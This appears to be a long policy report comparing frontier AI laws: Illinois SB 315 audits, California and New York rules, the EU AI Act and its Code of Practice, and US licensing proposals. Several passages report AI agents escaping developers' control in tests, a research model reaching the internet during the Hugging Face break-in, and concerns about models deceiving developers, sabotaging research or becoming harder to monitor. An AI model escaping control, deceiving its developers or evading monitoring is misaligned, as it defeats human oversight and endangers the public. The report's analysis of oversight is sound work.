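A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without registering. This makes registration somewhat like a licence, but the developer only has to supply details such as its address, owners and contacts, and the state cannot refuse registration on safety grounds. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

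### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, submit the internal-use summaries and avoid false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

Lawyers also disagree about what the audit covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of the framework requirements. The act's wording falls between the two. An auditor may still examine how a developer handles incidents, because the framework has to describe that.

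The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. It also does not limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client.

Auditors must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may know too little about AI and safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet established such standards for frontier model safety.

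### One audit, from appointment to court

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that two outside experts will test a new model's biological safeguards before staff use the model widely. In March 2028 the developer hires an audit firm. The firm is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditors to read the most sensitive files on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

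The auditors compare the experts' reports with the records of internal use and find that hundreds of employees were using one model three weeks before the experts finished. They record this as a material deviation, note the developer's explanation that a deadline had moved, and recommend a technical lock on new models. They must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report and delivers it to the developer on 1 September.

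The developer now has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The two state bodies can ask to see the report, but only with those redactions. The auditor has no duty to warn the state directly, even if it finds something alarming.

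A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, so the attorney general could sue it. Nobody else can sue under the act. A court could impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The developer can keep selling the model throughout, and neither the auditor nor the state can suspend a model under the act because of what an audit finds.

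The process is also slow. The model in this example might be a year old when the attorney general reads about it, and the developer may already have replaced it. The act requires a developer to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for the report, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

### A test that developers write themselves

If the same developer's framework had said that the company "may" ask outside experts to test its safeguards, the auditors would have found no deviation, even though employees would have used the model just as early. A framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and internal use, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer can make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

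Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI "may solicit" advice from external experts when it assesses risks or decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. An auditor would have to find that the company had complied with this provision even if it had consulted no one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

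Illinois will require a developer that weakens its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the change cannot be completely secret. California already has a similar rule, but Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions often leave out material changes. An auditor could report every weakening by comparing each year's framework with the last, although the Illinois act does not require this.

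One argument for the law is that an audit can expose false claims that a reader of published documents usually can't detect. If a company says it completed a test before release, an auditor can check the dates. False statements about compliance are themselves a violation, so audits make it riskier for a company to exaggerate its precautions. Auditors also assess internal controls, so they can report that the head of safety has no real power even if the company's framework never promised any. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

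Verification may also build expertise that governments lack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law, argues that rules of this kind should produce evidence for better ones later. Such rules leave companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and give public bodies a way to check it. The careers of the report's contributors suggest that this expertise will not all stay in government. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

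These are good reasons to have audits, and they would apply equally to audits against an outside standard. For now, auditors under the Illinois law can catch a developer that breaks its promises, but not if it promised too little in the first place.

### What California and New York require

The Illinois law borrows heavily from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and from New York's RAISE Act of December 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the three laws.

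| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
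| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins treats the three laws' thresholds as practically identical. But Levi and colleagues say the New York law covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and counts harm as catastrophic at 100 people rather than 50. They may be relying on an earlier version of the bill.

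California could have had mandatory audits before Illinois, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That earlier bill would have required audits, created a regulatory board and banned the deployment of some models, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). The analysis concludes that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same complaint and points out that the state will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to discover violations. It also quotes Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

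On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI law from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client company for what is being audited. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which must show the state that they know how to assess AI risks and must disclose funding that might affect their independence.

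Neither law obliges a developer to have an audit. California will therefore register auditors whom frontier developers need not hire, while Illinois will require audits but keep no register of auditors. SB 813 may still give companies a reason to volunteer. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An article on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. An audit could also count against a company. If the auditor reported a serious fault and the company released the model without fixing it, the report would be strong evidence that the company knew of the risk.

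Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order, N-9-26, that brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the state's deadline for opening the register of auditors. The order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to advise, with outside experts, on four stronger measures: placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", and wider incident reporting.

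### Washington's voluntary alternative

Other states may follow Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and Lehane writes that OpenAI supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. He uses the term "reverse federalism" for states agreeing on common rules that Congress can later adopt. In September he said several serious frontier safety bills were taking shape in Congress and urged it to act before it adjourned. If a federal rule includes equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can accept compliance with that rule in place of compliance with its own law.

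The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it.

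Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, he ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court unless Congress had clearly delegated the power.

### What has changed so far

The clearest effect of the state laws is on paperwork. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315. It wrote that it had developed the document to explain how it meets its regulatory obligations, and named it as its framework under SB 53. It promised to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish justifications for material changes within 30 days. These promises largely follow the law's requirements, so there is little doubt that the law prompted them.

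However, OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework may have made the company's older promises harder to enforce. The clause on halting development of Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI keeps separately for practices that can go beyond the law. The new framework has a tier for the same level of cyber ability but no such clause. It rules out deployment when the remaining risk is too high, but is vaguer about when training must stop. A state could probably fine OpenAI for breaking the halt clause only if it showed that the clause was part of the legally required framework, or that OpenAI had made false statements about following it.

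The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, before OpenAI had published the new document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reports that OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Midas argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI seemed not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, which it said requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

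There is no known public finding against OpenAI, so the episode is evidence of a dispute rather than a violation. An auditor could have checked which safeguards were in place, but would still have had to choose between two interpretations of a text that OpenAI had written and could revise.

Incident reporting also has a gap. Under the Illinois definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or physical injury. The other qualifying incidents are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a developer would have to report a similar one could depend on whether the model's behaviour counted as deception. In his order, Newsom asked for advice on adding loss-of-control events to California's reporting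 rules, which suggests that officials see a similar gap there. OpenAI itself now supports a duty to notify any organisation whose security its models breach during development or testing.

California's strongest enforcement so far has relied on older law. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the break-in, accusing the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so the state might also be able to cite a breach of SB 53, but press accounts of the suit do not mention one.

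California's complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 times that agents escaped the company's control in tests, according to International Business Times UK. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes before the attack, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

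The remedies that California and Florida are seeking could restrain OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would go further than SB 315.

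### The fines and the stakes

A company with annual revenue of $500 million, just below the level at which the audit duty applies, earns $1 million in about 18 hours, and a company 100 times that size earns it in about ten minutes. A $1 million fine may be enough to make developers file reports on time, because filing costs little. A thorough audit may cost more than the fine, although few companies would want the publicity of having refused one.

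The maximum fines are far too small to deter a developer from releasing a model too early. In the invented example of a release worth an extra $1 billion, the developer gained by waiting only if the expected penalty was above $500 million. At Illinois rates, the state would have to prove about 170 violations to reach that sum, even if it were certain to catch every one. A developer that had promised to finish a safety test before release could break the promise, pay the maximum fine for a first violation and keep 99.9% of the extra money.

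A developer may worry more about the published audit report than about the fine. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the Illinois act, but the act leaves their rights under other laws intact. In a suit under those laws, they could cite an auditor's signed statement that the developer had skipped its own test.

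## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union can fine an AI developer far more than Illinois can, and it can also take a model off the market. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that nobody could enforce these duties for the first year, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not yet have the power to investigate and fine developers. The Commission's AI Office now enforces them.

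### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act's safety duties apply only to models with *systemic risk*, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. The Illinois threshold is ten times as high, and the heaviest duties there also depend on revenue, so the European rules cover more models and companies.

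The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's abilities do not justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Publishing a model's weights for anyone to use does not remove the duties.

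Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Article 55 of the Act then requires them to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

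### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 covers all this in a few lines, so the Commission asked independent experts to write the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

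| Stage | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|
| Before release | To finish a safety framework at least two weeks ahead, and to review it every year |
| During development | To run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as a certain amount of training |
| At release | To send the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim version with the full report up to 15 business days later |
| After release | To update the report when its reasoning no longer holds, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
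| After a serious incident | To send a first report within 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

The framework must contain *risk acceptance criteria*. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers, usually by what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable, with a margin for error. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

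As in Illinois, the company writes its own criteria. But an Illinois auditor has to accept even a weak framework as the standard, whereas the AI Office can object that such a framework does not satisfy Article 55. The Office also receives the full framework and every update, so it could detect unannounced changes by comparing versions.

Independent outside evaluators must normally test each model too, though they cannot block its release. The Code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. Because few qualified evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

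### Who signed

The European Commission lists Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It wrote in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright chapter went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

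### Training and internal use

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from "development". The two provisions are compatible if Article 55 covers how a model was built only once the developer puts it on the market in Europe, but then a developer may not have to assess the risks of a model it never puts on the market.

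How the Act applies to internal deployment is also uncertain. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff use such a model to write software might therefore already have duties under the Act. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives four arguments for that conclusion from the Act's rules on scope, and arguments against it from the research exclusions.

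The break-in at Hugging Face, which affected European customers, made this dispute a practical one. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

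Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, agree with Scannell about the wording. They complain in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an Agence France-Presse report, that the gap leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Even if the Commission is right, it can act only after a model has escaped. It could punish a developer for a badly run test but could not stop the test beforehand. The Act's coverage is least clear for unreleased research models, such as the one mainly behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

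### How the Commission could stop a model

Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe on 1 March and sends its Model Report the same day. The AI Office thinks the tests for biological weapons were too weak. It could then proceed as follows:

1. It demands the test records under Article 91.
2. If the records do not settle the matter, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so under Article 92. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel.
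3. It discusses the results with the company. If the company offers better safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise, the Commission can use Article 93. It can request safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The company can respond before the decision and appeal to the EU's Court of Justice afterwards.

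Customers could use the model during the first three steps, which might take months. The developer needs no approval before release, so the model stays on sale if the AI Office is too busy to read the report. An offshore oil company in Britain, by contrast, could not operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Requiring approval first would also put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the Act the Commission has to find grounds to intervene.

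The fines are high enough to affect a large company's decisions. A company with an annual turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model early left the developer 0.5 billion dollars ahead. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine would cancel that gain. Having to withdraw a model could cost even more. If a fifth of the same company's total revenue came from one model's sales in Europe, three months off the market there would cost it 2.5 billion euros in revenue.

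Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine developers for negligent as well as intentional infringements, so they can't protect themselves from fines by not looking for dangers.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August, when it requested information from AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most recipients were therefore asked about transparency and copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

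Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler is probably better informed about the date, because his firm represents model developers in the EU. Despite the title, ignoring a request under Article 91 can lead to a fine.

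The Commission then took a firmer public tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

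In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what each company had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had not announced that either company had broken the Act.

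In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to go further and use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check claims about computing power and test results.

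That would take staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's employees work on AI safety. This is far more than METR's six people at Anthropic, but the 40 must cover every company whose models carry systemic risk, and they do not work inside any of them.

Europe also depends heavily on American models, as an EU official acknowledged to Agence France-Presse, so withdrawing one would hurt European businesses as well as its developer. This makes a recall less likely, although the Commission could still fine the developer without withdrawing the model.

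### Whether developers behaved differently

Many documents written for the Code describe work companies were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, had safety frameworks before the Act's duties began. A new title and format, like those of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, are not evidence of greater caution. The Code's real additions are full reports to a regulator, deadlines and the regulator's right to challenge a company's reasoning.

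The Act may have changed incident reporting. Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of the summer's break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had promised such reports under the Code, and the Commission was about to gain its power to fine them. They might have told European officials even without the Act. The dates of their reports are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they met the five-day deadline.

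There is less evidence of extra testing. The Commission says that several developers have complied with its requests, but it hasn't named them or described what they did. According to MEXC's *Brussels opens separate AI safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model in May 2026, before access became compulsory. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test Anthropic's Mythos only after months of negotiation, partly because the American government had restricted the model's distribution abroad.

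American restrictions also caused the clearest case of Europeans losing access to frontier models. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June to comply with an American national security order. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, but it told Axios that it was concerned about European data-protection law rather than the AI Act. Neither case is evidence that the Act delayed a release.

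OpenAI's September pause came about a month after the first requests, but OpenAI attributed it to a research model that had reached the internet.

### The objection that Europe is slowing useful products

When Google signed the Code, it warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. More than 40 heads of European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Their concern is reasonable, because an unclear duty can delay a product that might have been safe, and leave customers without it, even if no official objects. Lawyers may advise a company to wait, and a smaller developer may lack the staff to write a long report.

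The Commission replies that the rules give companies clearer obligations. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models, and they can finish the Model Report up to three weeks after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, also argues that competition may push companies to release products they have not tested enough. She says in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company should not put a system on the market if it says that system is very dangerous.

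Neither side has measured the cost or the benefit. If signatories mostly relabelled existing work, the Code cannot have done much to slow them or make them safer. Stricter enforcement would probably increase both effects.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to lead the writing of the EU safety standards that will follow the Code, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. If a developer follows an official European standard that covers the duties in Article 55, the authorities must presume that it complies with them. A weak standard would therefore make it harder for the AI Office to challenge a developer's precautions.

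## Licensing: proposals for AI, drug approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the European Union, a developer can release a frontier model without prior permission, though the Commission may object afterwards. A licensing system would require permission before release. Medicines and airliners already need such permission, but the process can go wrong. Economists have blamed American drug law for keeping useful medicines from patients, and the American aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed less than five months apart.

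### What a licence could cover

Proposals for "licensing AI" often differ in what a government would license, which could be a company, a training run, a release or an organisation that tests models.

| Who or what needs the licence | What the authority examines | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Security, staff and safety management | All frontier work by an unfit company | A competent company can still build a dangerous model |
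| Training run | Forecasts of the model's abilities, containment, protection of the weights | A run before it starts, or at a checkpoint | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
| Release | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Sale of the model, or publication of its weights | Staff may have used the model for months already |
| Testing body | Expertise, independence and methods | Work by unqualified evaluators | Developers can ignore the results unless another rule stops them |

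California's planned register of auditors is a mild version of the last kind. The four kinds can be combined. For example, a licensed testing body might examine a model, and a government agency might then use the results to decide whether it can be released.

A licensing law has to specify which models need a licence. Computing power is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training. But better methods can make a smaller model just as dangerous, so the law might also use test results. The developer would then apply, perhaps 60 days before it wants to release the model, and submit a safety case, its test records and a copy of the model for the authority to examine.

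The authority can approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions, such as selling it only to customers whose identity the company has checked. The law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. An understaffed authority will let through models that nobody has examined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and will hold up the whole industry if it counts as refusal.

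A developer that is refused a license needs a court or tribunal to appeal to, and the law must specify whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. Revocation works only for a model that runs on the company's own computers. Nobody can recall published weights, so the authority has to make the right decision before they are released.

### From the first proposals to a draft bill

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the case for licensing in detail. Some of its 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and ways to enforce the standards.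 One enforcement option was to require a licence to deploy a model or, more intrusively, to develop one. The paper also warned that heavy rules could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

Sam Altman had made a similar suggestion to a Senate committee in May 2023, when he called for an agency that could license the most capable AI efforts and take the licence away. That month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

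In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for licensing companies, under which an independent body would have registered and audited developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, focused on models instead. It would have barred developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have had to take part in the tests but not pass them, so the bill stopped short of licensing, although the department would have had to plan a permanent system.

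By June 2026 the two leading AI companies disagreed about whether an evaluator's findings should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal that month could not block deployment. Eight days after that proposal, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block a deployment.

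In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he now wanted more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he had feared that a law written before the dangers were clear would create useless paperwork and miss the real risks. He thought the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had since settled the question. He proposed compulsory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The tester, which would have to be qualified, could be an agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposal went far beyond anything then under serious consideration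 in Washington.

The bill that Anthropic later drafted and shared privately with members of Congress was much more cautious. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster on the scale that Illinois counts as catastrophic (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured). Only cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that get out of control would count. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, adds that no other federal agency could stop a model on its own. Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

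Under this draft, a developer can release a model without permission, and the government must get a judge's approval to stop it. If the evidence about a biological risk were ambiguous, as Anthropic's own results were, the department would probably lose and the model would stay in use. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official with a grudge, but it gives up the main advantage of a licence, which is that the developer bears the burden of proof.

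### What the November essays ask for

On 30 November Amodei asked for much stronger powers. According to Mynavi News, the "early outline" of legislation in Amodei's second essay on pacing would require a developer to assess the risks when it began training a new frontier model and again when it began using the model internally. Government bodies or authorised third parties would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could follow a clear procedure to stop its release, internal use or further training. They could also stop a model that reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

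The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would apply before a much more capable model could help improve the next generation, and the agency could extend it. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The wait would work like a licence that an agency grants automatically unless it objects in time. Such a rule is easier to administer than a full review, because checking dates is easier than judging whether a model is safe. Someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait.

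The essay also differs from the draft bill on state law. Baker Botts reports that the bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei writes in the essay, as quoted by Lotz, that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's position may have changed, since the draft was early and private and the essay appeared several weeks after the draft was first reported.

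Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the tests and audits would have any force. He notes that all the major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law without examining much. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it treats as its real one.

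Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

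They suggest measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If *p*_i is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*_1 + ln *p*_2 + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower figures mean better prediction. (Models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.) Perplexity is easy to calculate and does not depend on a list of known dangers. However, it varies with the text used and with how a model divides that text into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture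 gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

The proposal also has no regulator. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to share standards, and say that society must ultimately decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Competitors who agreed to limit their products might also need protection from competition law. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

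Others think neither company goes far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some AI safety experts do not expect Amodei's rules to prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the essay by promoting his own bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the proposals in the table below by the end of November 2026. The details come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

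| Proposal | Power to stop a developer | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The commerce secretary could suspend training, internal use or release that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee, with 11 co-sponsors in November |
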